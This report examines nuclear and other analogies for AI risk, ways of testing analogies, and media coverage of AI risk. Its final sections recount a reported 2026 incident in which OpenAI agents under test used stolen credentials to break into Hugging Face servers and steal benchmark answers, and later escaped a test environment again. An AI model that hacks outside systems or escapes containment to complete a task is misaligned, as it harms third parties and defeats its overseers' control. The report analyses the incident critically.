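Scientists who know about a danger that others can't see still have a duty to speak up, but the history of nuclear weapons gives no reason to grant them special authority over the remedy. Niels Bohr, a leading physicist, appealed to both Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy. Later negotiations failed because of Soviet suspicion, American domestic politics and worries about national sovereignty, and expertise in physics didn't help with any of these.

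During the Manhattan Project, Soviet spies obtained important information about the atomic bomb despite tight security at Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed it. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that an AI company shouldn't leave its safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system, because rivals who had stolen or copied its ideas would be close behind, leaving little time for the research.

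### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air. If each reaction produced enough heat to start more, the whole atmosphere could burn. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who had hired him, not to Albert Einstein as in the 2023 film, according to Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer*. The physicists calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it and die out. The bomb test, code-named Trinity, took place in July 1945.

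Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI safety, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release an all-powerful system. He and three students proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that such a system would escape human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that he had calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

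Writers on AI often add that Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The MIRI reliability engineer used that figure as a standard for judging residual risk, but it is poorly sourced. Nautilus traces it to an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton and published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, 14 years after the test. In Nautilus' account of the article, Compton decided the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate allegedly met that limit.

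*Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) gives a different version, quoting *The Guardian* as reporting that Compton calculated the odds to be slightly less than one in three million. That figure is a ninth of three in a million, and it is an estimate of the danger rather than a limit on what he would accept. Nautilus discusses Buck's article directly, so its version is more likely to be right, and someone probably swapped the numbers later. Both versions rely on one man's recollection, written up by someone else for a popular magazine, which is weak evidence for a historical safety standard.

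The timing of the calculations has also become confused. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the physicists did them only after the Trinity test, and that by one account Fermi had put the danger as high as 10 percent. In fact the physicists studied the problem before the test, but the written report, which Teller co-wrote, dates from 1946. Matheny may have mistaken the date of the report for the date of the work. His advice to assess such risks beforehand is still sound.

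Even if Compton did set the limit, it is a poor model for AI. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means roughly 7,000 expected deaths for a single test. Compton and his colleagues would also have both measured the risk and decided, in secret, how much of it the rest of the world should bear, and Chauncey Starr thought technologists should not have both roles.

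The calculation is harder to copy for AI than the story makes it seem. The Manhattan Project physicists could compare the energy a reaction would release with the energy it would lose. AI scientists have no comparable equation for whether a superintelligent system would escape, so Tegmark's 90 percent estimate depends on assumptions about machines that nobody has built.

Physicists make mistakes even when they have the equations. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected an explosion equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, would contribute almost nothing. The unexpected fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

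A very low calculated risk is therefore only as good as the calculation. Suppose that the physicists had a 1-in-1,000 chance of having made a basic mistake about the atmosphere, and that if they had, the chance of disaster was 1 in 100. The possibility of a mistake alone would add

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10 in a million,

which is more than three times the limit in Buck's article. If an AI company announced a chance of catastrophe of one in a million, the public would need to know how likely the company was to have misunderstood its own system. After the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, nobody should assume that the answer is less than 1 in 1,000.

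### What researchers get from the comparison

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed how scholars use nuclear history to think about governing AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for work in English. She kept publications that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, then added others from their reference lists. The resulting 43 works cover four areas: the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

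Writers on domestic safety regulation were quite optimistic about the comparison. They recommend, for instance, requiring AI developers to show that certain risks are below a preset limit, as nuclear operators do. But most studies of proposals for an AI version of the IAEA stress the idea's limitations, including the IAEA's own trouble enforcing its rules and the difficulty of monitoring software. Scholars also tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole isn't an arms race, although countries may race to build particular AI weapons.

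Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It can supply concepts. For example, one group of researchers combined ideas from nuclear arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can sometimes increase risk because it encourages a competitor to deploy an immature system sooner. Policymakers can also learn what to avoid from failures such as the Baruch Plan. History can also make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people considered handing control of the atomic bomb to an international body, so similar ideas about AI are less outlandish than they sound.

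This is a good defence of using the comparison in research, but a weaker defence of using it in public, partly because of how Hatz chose the works. She left out those that didn't study a nuclear case or theory closely enough and those that made no recommendations about AI. The sample therefore consists largely of work by people who found the comparison worth pursuing, and it can't show how often the comparison misleads everyone else. The comparison is also harder to qualify in public, because a headline writer has about ten words to convey differences between AI and nuclear technology that a scholar can spend thirty pages explaining.

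Fujimoto and Benz rely on nuclear arms control in their own paper for three reasons. They think military AI could pose existential dangers comparable to those of nuclear weapons, that no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits they could check, and that AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. They admit that no analogy fully captures AI and accept some loss of precision for the sake of clarity.

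Their point about the historical record is the best of the three because it rests on what governments have done. That record became less encouraging in February 2026, when New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired. The appeal to shared ideas makes sense at a machine learning conference, where a reader who knows about deterrence can follow a technical argument faster. A general audience is more likely to associate nuclear weapons with mushroom clouds and the end of the world.

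### Whether the comparison exaggerates the danger

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons probably makes people overestimate how much anyone knows about the danger. They may imagine a finished weapon, a proven ability to destroy cities and a catastrophe that happens in a single day, none of which matches what AI scientists know about extinction from AI. LeCun's version of the comparison has a related problem, because it reassures people about AI only as much as they already feel safe from nuclear war.

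The same comparison can make people underestimate how hard the danger would be to contain. A few governments own all the world's nuclear weapons, satellites can watch many nuclear sites, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Someone who applies that record to AI may conclude that the world has already handled a worse danger. But there are many AI companies, their models can be copied, and a catastrophe might happen without anyone deciding to cause it. A listener could easily make both mistakes at once, feeling too certain that AI can kill everyone and too confident that governments could stop it.

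Engineers see the safeguards of a nuclear plant as among the strictest in any industry, but many of the lay people whom Slovic and his colleagues questioned thought nuclear power much riskier than the experts did. The power plant comparison in Robinson's proposal may make people who share that view more frightened of AI, even though he was describing a way to make it safer.

A speaker can avoid much of the confusion over nuclear analogies by naming the feature that AI and nuclear technology are supposed to share. That feature might be inspection, as in "An AI company should have to satisfy an independent inspector before it runs a more dangerous system, as a nuclear operator does." It might also be control of supply, as in "Governments can limit who trains the largest models by controlling chips, as they limit access to enriched uranium," which a critic can answer with evidence of smuggling.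 "AI is like nuclear weapons" could mean either of these or several other things, so people will argue about it without discovering which claim they disagree on.

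## Other analogies and how to test them

People compare AI with many things besides nuclear technology. Hatz mentions aviation, the internet, climate change, the human brain and first contact with aliens. For these comparisons too, it helps to ask which feature AI is supposed to share with the other thing, because the argument depends on that feature.

### How an argument by analogy works

Someone who argues by analogy notes that a new case resembles a familiar one in some respects and infers that it does so in another. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, an online essay, gives an example: AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI.

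In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) proposed a theory of which features people carry over in an analogy. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, the nucleus stands for the sun and the electrons for the planets. Students drop the sun's own attributes, such as its yellow color, but keep the relations between objects, so they infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun. They also prefer relations that belong to one connected system. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but only its mass helps explain why they revolve around it, so students carry over "heavier than" and leave out "hotter than".

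On this theory, the cigarette argument is weak. Governments restrict smoking because it is addictive and slowly poisons smokers and people nearby. If AI harmed people in the same way, age limits, health warnings and high taxes might make sense. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers causes harm differently, so the cigarette comparison shows only that governments often regulate dangerous products.

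A closely matched analogy can still lead to a false conclusion. Physicists long ago gave up the idea that electrons orbit like planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives another example. The microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes are some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the ancient planet is the better candidate for life because cold makes survival harder. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore sets two conditions for a good argument by analogy. The known case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the conclusion, and the new case must have no difference that would break that connection.

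People are also bad at finding the most useful comparison. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to argue persuasively about a situation whose structure matched that of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also looked like the film on the surface, 70 percent used the film in their argument, compared with 30 percent when only the structure matched. Experts in a subject do better, which is a modest reason to let people who know both AI and the other field choose the analogy.

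### Explaining a risk and giving evidence for it

Hinton's analogy of a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over explains why a 10 percent risk is a lot. It can't show that the risk from AI is 10 percent, because nothing about cars is evidence of how large that risk is. An analogy used to explain a claim only needs to be clear, but one used as evidence has to meet Bartha's conditions.

In 1749, Benjamin Franklin used an analogy to form a hypothesis he could test. He listed 12 features that lightning shares with electricity in a laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and the ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracts electricity, so he thought it would probably attract lightning too. But he didn't treat the list as proof, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." A speaker on AI can likewise use an analogy to show that a danger deserves investigation, then say what the investigation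 has found so far.

### Maas's review of 55 analogies

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and governance, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorted them into five categories. The table gives one from each.

| What the analogy describes | Example | What it draws policymakers' attention to |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A black box | Opacity and loss of human control |
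| How AI works | "Autocomplete on steroids" | Bias and the limits of AI's understanding |
| How people relate to AI | An animal | Who is liable for what it does |
| How people use AI | A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between states and the spread of the technology |
| Unintended effects of AI | A pollutant of society | The reliability of online information |

Maas thinks analogies can influence policy at five stages. The first is invention, where calling electric vehicles "computers on wheels" may have helped keep engineers and investors interested during a slump. At the second, analogies affect which academic fields study a technology and what tools they bring. At the third, they affect the political agenda. Campaigners won support for bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines by stressing the injuries they cause, but the same approach has worked less well against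 "killer robots".

The fourth stage is policymaking, where an analogy makes some remedies look natural. Calling AI a product, for instance, makes product safety law seem to fit, although that law may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a model. The last stage is legislation and the courts. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Some critics of that description instead compared the systems to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would suggest that training the systems does not infringe copyright.

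Maas's examples show that people fight over analogies and expect them to matter, but the examples are weaker evidence of how much analogies change the outcome. The US military treated the internet as a "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, and later set up a Cyber Command, but it might have done so whatever it called the internet. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than those who read about it as a "virus", but both groups mostly favoured them.

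An analogy can also distract people by what it leaves out. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) gives the example of the AI "race", which emphasises speed at the expense of safety. Stone drew a list of 49 recurring frames from 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies, partly to help journalists and policymakers notice which frames are missing from a debate.

### Five comparisons and the policies they suggest

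**Pandemics.** People who compare AI to a pandemic usually want governments to act early. In an outbreak, if infections double every three days, a government that waits 12 days faces 16 times as many. But AI improves because companies spend money on chips and research, not because one model infects another, so a 12-day delay doesn't multiply the problem in the same way. The comparison fits much better for one danger, an AI agent that copies itself from computer to computer.

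The institutions differ too. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* points out that countries have mandatory rules for reporting diseases to well-known bodies, as well as standards for handling dangerous pathogens, though laboratories often ignore the weaker standards. AI had nothing as well established. Telling people to "treat AI like a pathogen" may therefore lead them to think that a working system already exists and only needs extending. Motives also differ, since hardly anyone wants a virus to spread, while millions want AI and pay for it.

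**Climate change.** This comparison suggests international agreements and a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. When one country shows restraint, every country benefits but that country bears most of the burden, so each is tempted to let the others act. This part of the comparison fits AI reasonably well. But governments can set limits in tonnes of carbon dioxide because a tonne warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, and AI risk has no such unit. AI scientists also disagree about the risk of extinction, and companies hold much of the evidence, whereas climate scientists agree on the main cause of warming and much of their data is public.

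An exchange in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* shows how people can argue about an analogy without addressing the same claim. An earlier post had mocked the idea that AI's present harms make its future ones less worrying, arguing that nobody would dismiss fears of famine by 2100 on the grounds that climate change is already feeding wildfires. A reader, Eugene Norman, objected that future climate change is the same process sped up, while today's narrow AI may never lead to superintelligence. The analogy shows that present harm is no argument against future harm. Norman's objection matters only if someone also uses the analogy to argue that the future harm is likely.

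**Social media.** Many people regret that governments were late to deal with social media, and conclude that governments should decide who is liable for AI before the industry gets too big to change. In the United States, a 1996 law known as Section 230 protects online services from liability for what their users post. Maas explains that if courts compare a chatbot to a search engine, its maker might share some of that protection. If they decide it creates its own content, the maker could be liable for its false statements.

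The second view seems closer to the facts, because a social network mostly passes on what people write while a chatbot composes its answers. But neither view covers AI agents that take actions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the harm didn't come from anything anyone read.

**Electricity.** Calling AI "the new electricity" suggests that governments should build infrastructure, train workers and make sure that everyone benefits. The comparison explains well that AI has uses in almost every industry, but it is a poor guide to risk. Electricity is the same whichever power station it comes from, and engineers understood what it would do in a wire, whereas two AI models can give the same patient different diagnoses that their makers can't fully explain. The comparison also suggests that governments could regulate AI companies as monopolies with duties to the public, as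 many do with electricity grids, which the companies might not like.

**Aviation.** Aircraft makers must get a design certified before it carries passengers, and some people want the same for AI models. Certification works because every aircraft built to a design behaves much like the ones the engineers tested. Copies of an AI model are identical, so this holds even better for AI. The comparison fails because, as Khlaaf and Myers West noted, regulators approve an aircraft against particular requirements, while a general-purpose model has no particular job. A regulator could perhaps certify a model for one stated use, such as transcribing doctors' notes.

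### Barnett's objection and the replies

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett complains that people keep mistaking analogies for arguments. He accepts analogies for explaining an idea, but objects that they give the false impression of "a specific, credible model of AI" when nobody has one.

Barnett also thinks people choose analogies selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a carefully raised animal can turn out dangerous, but to show that this is likely, she would have to consider all the relevant cases, including the friendly ones.

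His question is a good one, but the retriever analogy has the same problem as the chimpanzee analogy. Dogs are mostly safe because people bred them to be safe over thousands of years. Whether AI is more like a dog or a chimpanzee depends on whether training shapes a model's aims as reliably as breeding shaped dogs, and the two sides disagree about that.

Some readers replied that nobody can think about something new without comparing it to something old. Even "AI is software" brings to mind word processors and spreadsheets, which don't circumvent people's controls. One critic pointed out that Barnett's picture of the future, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", makes them sound like children. Barnett answered that he had clearly labelled the passage as a picture and not an argument. The critic thought a hidden comparison like this was worse than an open one, which people can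 at least see and attack.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) partly supports this reply. It criticizes an "analogy trap" in AI policy but accepts that institutions normally learn by analogy, and it cautions that listing AI's differences doesn't show how AI should fit into existing law. Its title also compares AI to an animal, which gives some support to the view that comparisons are unavoidable.

The reply is right about how people think, but it doesn't answer most of Barnett's objection. A scientist who gets an idea from an analogy still has to support it with evidence that doesn't depend on the analogy, as Franklin did. Barnett's advice is harder to follow in a two-minute interview, where a speaker may not have time for both an analogy and a detailed argument. Another reader suggested a sensible compromise, which is to offer a second plausible analogy and explain where AI falls between the two.

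### The public's own comparisons

Speakers should also know what their audience already compares AI to. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans, recruited online between May 2023 and August 2024, for the best metaphor for how AI works. The sample closely matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The researchers removed unusable answers, including some that ChatGPT had probably written, which left 11,790 metaphors. Most of these fell into 20 groups.

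In the largest of the 20 groups, people compared AI to a tool (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) or a search engine (9 percent). Others compared it to an assistant, a library, a child or a genie. About 1 percent compared it to a god and 0.5 percent, or 57 people, to a thief. No group was about bombs, diseases or the climate, although some people mentioned the Terminator and one called AI "a tame wolf".

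People who hear that AI is like a nuclear weapon may therefore be thinking of something more like a calculator, which is a reason to explain the comparison carefully. But the researchers asked about how AI works, and the same people might have given more worrying answers if asked what could go wrong. They also answered well before the break-ins of 2026.

The share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34 percent over the period. A measure of how warm the metaphors sounded rose by 41 percent, while a measure of competence fell by 8 percent. Comparisons to a god or a brain were associated with more trust in AI, and comparisons to a thief with less. The study can't show whether the metaphors caused the trust or expressed it.

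*Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, a post on the blog *Making Science Public*, reports the opposite change, from magical metaphors such as the crystal ball in 2024 to critical ones such as "snake oil" in 2025. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The blog's 2024 list came from public discussion and its 2025 list mainly from academic writing, so much of the change may be due to the different sources.

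### A short test

Four steps, which draw on Gentner, Bartha, Maas and Barnett, can help a speaker or a listener judge an analogy:

1. Name the mechanism that the two cases share, and say how it leads to the conclusion.
2. List the differences that bear on that conclusion, and ignore the rest.
3. Try a rival analogy and see whether it leads somewhere else.
4. State the claim without any analogy and see whether the evidence still supports it.

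One claim is that an independent body should investigate serious AI accidents and publish its findings, as investigators do after a plane crash. Publishing findings helps in aviation because many airlines fly the same type of aircraft. If investigators trace a crash to a faulty part, every airline can replace that part before it fails again. Findings about AI accidents could help in a similar way, because many customers use the same model and different companies can make the same mistake in setting up a test.

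AI accidents differ from plane crashes in three ways that affect the conclusion. A plane crash is obvious, but an AI accident can go unnoticed for months, as one of Anthropic's did, so investigators would need access to company records and companies would need a duty to report accidents. Investigators can often trace a crash to a particular part or decision. Anthropic traced its incidents to a configuration mistake, but nobody can yet reliably explain why a neural network chose a particular action. New models also appear every few months, so a report that took two years would often describe a model that hardly anyone still used. Other differences, such as the fact that AI doesn't carry passengers, don't affect the conclusion.

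Computer security is a good rival analogy. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often publish it so that the maker can repair it and users can protect themselves. Maas warns that this may not work for AI, since some of the weaknesses AI exploits are in people and institutions, which are much harder to repair than software. A full public report could then help attackers more than defenders. The analogy doesn't refute the claim, but it suggests that investigators should sometimes delay or withhold the details.

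Without any analogy, the claim is that a company has reasons to play down its own mistakes, that other companies may be making the same ones, and that an outsider with access to the records could find the causes and warn the other companies. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic give some support to the idea that companies make the same mistakes, and Anthropic's first search, which missed an incident, shows why a second reviewer would help. The least certain part is whether investigators could find a cause that lies inside the model.

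## How media framing changes the perceived seriousness of AI risk

Warnings and analogies about AI usually reach the public through journalists, who choose the headline, whom to quote and which fact comes first. Those choices can make the same event look like a narrowly avoided catastrophe or an embarrassing mistake. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far accounts can differ even when journalists at many outlets work from the same few facts.

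### What happened in July

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind an intrusion that Hugging Face had reported the week before. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking so it could see everything the models could do.

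The test, ExploitGym, contains 869 hacking exercises. Newport explains in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that a language model can't break into anything by itself, because it only produces text. A separate program, the harness, prompts the model for a plan and for the code for each step, then runs the code. Most exercises come with a suggested weakness to attack, but models often find another way in. This time the plan was to get onto the internet and break into the Hugging Face server that held the answers.

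The damage the companies first disclosed was limited. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets. Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

### Four accounts of the same attack

ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), by Associated Press journalists, begins by comparing the attack to science fiction. It quotes Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who called the attack a "warning shot" and a reason not to make models any smarter. According to Newport, The Wall Street Journal called the attack "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares".

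Other journalists blamed people. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026), a round-up of press comment, quotes Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai of TechCrunch, who traced the breach to a "very human mistake". OpenAI's supposedly isolated test environment contained third-party software that was apparently insecure. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic worried more about the internet itself, which he called "full of rickety and vulnerable code".

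John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the disclosure also suited OpenAI, which needed to raise money and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He said that when the company describes its models as dangerous, investors take that to mean the models are powerful.

All four accounts could be true at once. They differ in which cause comes first, and that can affect what a reader wants done about it.

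| What the account stresses | Who stressed it | What a reader might want done |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems escaped human control | Soares | Slow down the development of more capable models |
| A company ran a careless test | Franceschi-Bicchierai | Set stricter rules for testing |
| The internet is badly defended | Wong | Repair weak software |
| OpenAI benefits from frightening stories | Thickstun | Have outsiders check what companies claim |

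Members of the US House of Representatives soon introduced a bill that would let the federal government shut down rogue AI models, The Week reported. That power follows naturally from the first account. It would do much less to protect a hospital with insecure software from criminals using an AI model that worked as they intended.

Journalists also shape the story by choosing whom to quote. The NPR and Scientific American articles quote eight people by name: two executives from Hugging Face, three people with a background in computer security, the head of an AI safety organisation, an AI policy researcher and a social scientist. Neither article introduces anyone as a safety engineer, a reliability engineer or a risk manager. The security experts come closest, and they were a sensible choice for a story about a break-in. But someone who investigates industrial accidents might have asked different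 questions, such as who approved the test and who had the authority to stop it.

### What "rogue" means

Many headlines described the agents as "rogue". The word could mean that the agents had malicious aims, that they disobeyed instructions, or that they did something OpenAI never wanted. Readers who think it means malice will imagine a much stranger event than readers who think it means unwanted behavior.

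Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". He told Scientific American that the system had been given a task and had carried it out by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

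The two men disagreed about whether an instruction includes the limits people take for granted, though neither claimed that the agents were malicious. If a manager tells a courier to deliver a parcel by noon and the courier steals a car to do it, the courier has completed the task, but few managers would say he had followed instructions.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that describing an AI agent as acting on its own makes it sound human and takes some of the blame off the company, even though people had decided to switch off the safeguards. His point about responsibility is sound, but the agents still acted independently, and a company can be entirely to blame for an attack that nobody there planned. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the attack showed more autonomy than he had seen in any earlier use of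 a language model for hacking.

Shea-Blymyer's own explanation shows how hard it is to avoid describing AI in human terms. He compared the agent to a student locked in a room who gets out, wonders who has the answers and goes to the teacher's house to steal them. The comparison makes the sequence of events easy to follow, but it also suggests that the agent has a mind and motives like a student's. A plainer sentence would leave out the drama but keep the reason to worry: "An AI system that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, which OpenAI had not intended."

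Cameron (2026) wrote in the Scientific American news report *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent "ran amok", a phrase Woodward rejected in the same magazine. Readers who saw only the news report would have missed Woodward's correction.

### Too much alarm or too little

Newport thought the early coverage was far too frightening. In his view, the attack revealed no surprising new ability, because ExploitGym tests for breaking through network restrictions and into servers. He cited Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had been using increasingly aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic and had been warned of a possible "breakaway hacking incident". OpenAI's staff were reportedly unsurprised. Newport blamed carelessness and told readers outside cybersecurity that they had little to worry about personally.

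His explanation of the cause is persuasive, but the reassurance doesn't follow from it. If staff expected an attack and the company still failed to prevent it, outsiders have more reason for concern. In a similar objection under his post, one reader argued that a competent system pursuing a narrow goal can do great harm without malice.

Later events also count against the reassurance. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune on 26 September, reported that agents had escaped a secure test environment again the previous weekend. OpenAI had improved its security after the July attack, but not enough. On 25 September, Fortune had reported that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. A reader who concluded in July that OpenAI only needed to be more careful would have underestimated how hard that was.

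Some of the September coverage was alarming without being very informative. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) made a forecast in its headline. A week later, CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026) said in its summary that AI agents' ability to share information "should worry us". Experts' nightmares are evidence that experts are worried, but not of how likely an attack is or what it might damage.

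The opposite complaint, that journalists underplay the danger, is harder to judge because OpenAI held most of the evidence. Combs (2026) raised both possibilities in The National two days after the disclosure, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* The FBI declined to comment, and others called for more transparency. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should share enough detail for other scientists to examine the failure. Until it did, journalists were relying heavily on the company's description, whether they called the attack a disaster or a blunder.

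These articles show the range of the coverage, but not how common each kind was. Measuring that requires a content analysis, in which researchers collect every article from a fixed period and have at least two people independently record which cause each article puts first and whom it quotes. The researchers then check how often those people agreed, since a category like "alarmist" is of little use if careful readers apply it to different articles.

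### Whether extinction warnings distract people

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, partly out of concern that it distracted from harms AI was already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that idea in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some saw headlines about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, and others saw headlines about AI's benefits.

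The headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of one, but did not reduce their concern about present harms. They remained much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about a future disaster. The university's account doesn't include the size of these effects.

An experiment may find no reduction in concern about present harms because it had too few participants to detect one. Suppose each experiment had 3,300 participants in three equal groups, and half of those who saw neutral headlines were worried about present harms. With 1,100 people in a group, researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of six percentage points, but they could easily miss a fall of one or two points. Experiments of roughly this size are therefore good evidence that doomsday headlines don't make people forget about present harms, but weaker evidence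 that they don't reduce concern at all.

Someone who reads a headline in a survey may also react differently from someone who sees similar headlines every day for a year. Distraction might also happen in institutions rather than in readers' minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Zurich result counts against distraction in individuals, but notes that it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister with ten AI specialists can't have all ten working full-time on both extinction and biased hiring software, however concerned voters are about both. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

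*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional version of the argument into steps that can be checked. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which in turn distract from present harms. This is true only if the talk caused the investment and the investment draws attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the investment, that ChatGPT's success brought in the money and also made people worry about where AI was heading. It also notes that companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. These points cast doubt on the argument but don't refute it. Records of how governments and research funders spent their money before and after 2023 would test it better than another survey of readers.

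### Which warnings people say would move them

Even if extinction warnings don't distract people, they may not persuade them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

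Each participant answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas someone rating them one at a time can call them all "very important".

In a simple version of the scoring, a message's score is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

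Every participant saw 60 messages (15 × 4), so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. If people chose a message as the most compelling 700 times and the least compelling 1,050 times, its score would be −0.1.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, followed by inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk last. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made a user doubt reality, pulled down the mental health average. The three messages about children had similar scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the exact wording.

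The ranking only compares the messages with each other, so it doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail to motivate people. In each question, people chose one message as "most compelling" and one as "least compelling", so the totals for the two choices are equal. Even if all 18 messages would persuade everyone to sign a petition, some would still have negative scores. The test also didn't measure what people later did.

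The paper's summary also slightly overstates the result. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the detailed results rank it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, and second-worst in some other groups. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations involved in campaigning and policy, and they wanted to find messages that would build demand for regulation. That doesn't invalidate the test, but an independent group should repeat it, particularly now that people have the events of 2026 in mind.

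### Why extinction may be a weak theme

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the low scores. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They also underestimate exponential growth. If an ability doubles every four months, it will be 64 times as great after two years, but someone who expects the first four months' gain to repeat will predict that it will be only 7 times as great. Finally, people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

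The first explanation fits badly with the Zurich experiments, in which catastrophic headlines increased people's fear of catastrophe. If participants had shut out reminders of death, that fear should have stayed the same. The third explanation is more convincing, and it may also explain why nuclear warnings have worked better. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion and policy. Its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. A speaker who compares AI to nuclear weapons can evoke those images, but people have no comparable memories involving AI.

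Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. The timing suggests that these stories prompted the searches. But searches measure curiosity, and people who already support regulation have little reason to search for it.

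The test doesn't resolve a problem with their advice to campaigners. They recommend vivid stories of real harm and explain that these work partly through the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They acknowledge that this can make an outcome seem more common than it is. A campaigner may accept that to get a law passed, but someone whose job is to help people understand a risk should also include whatever is known about how often such harm occurs.

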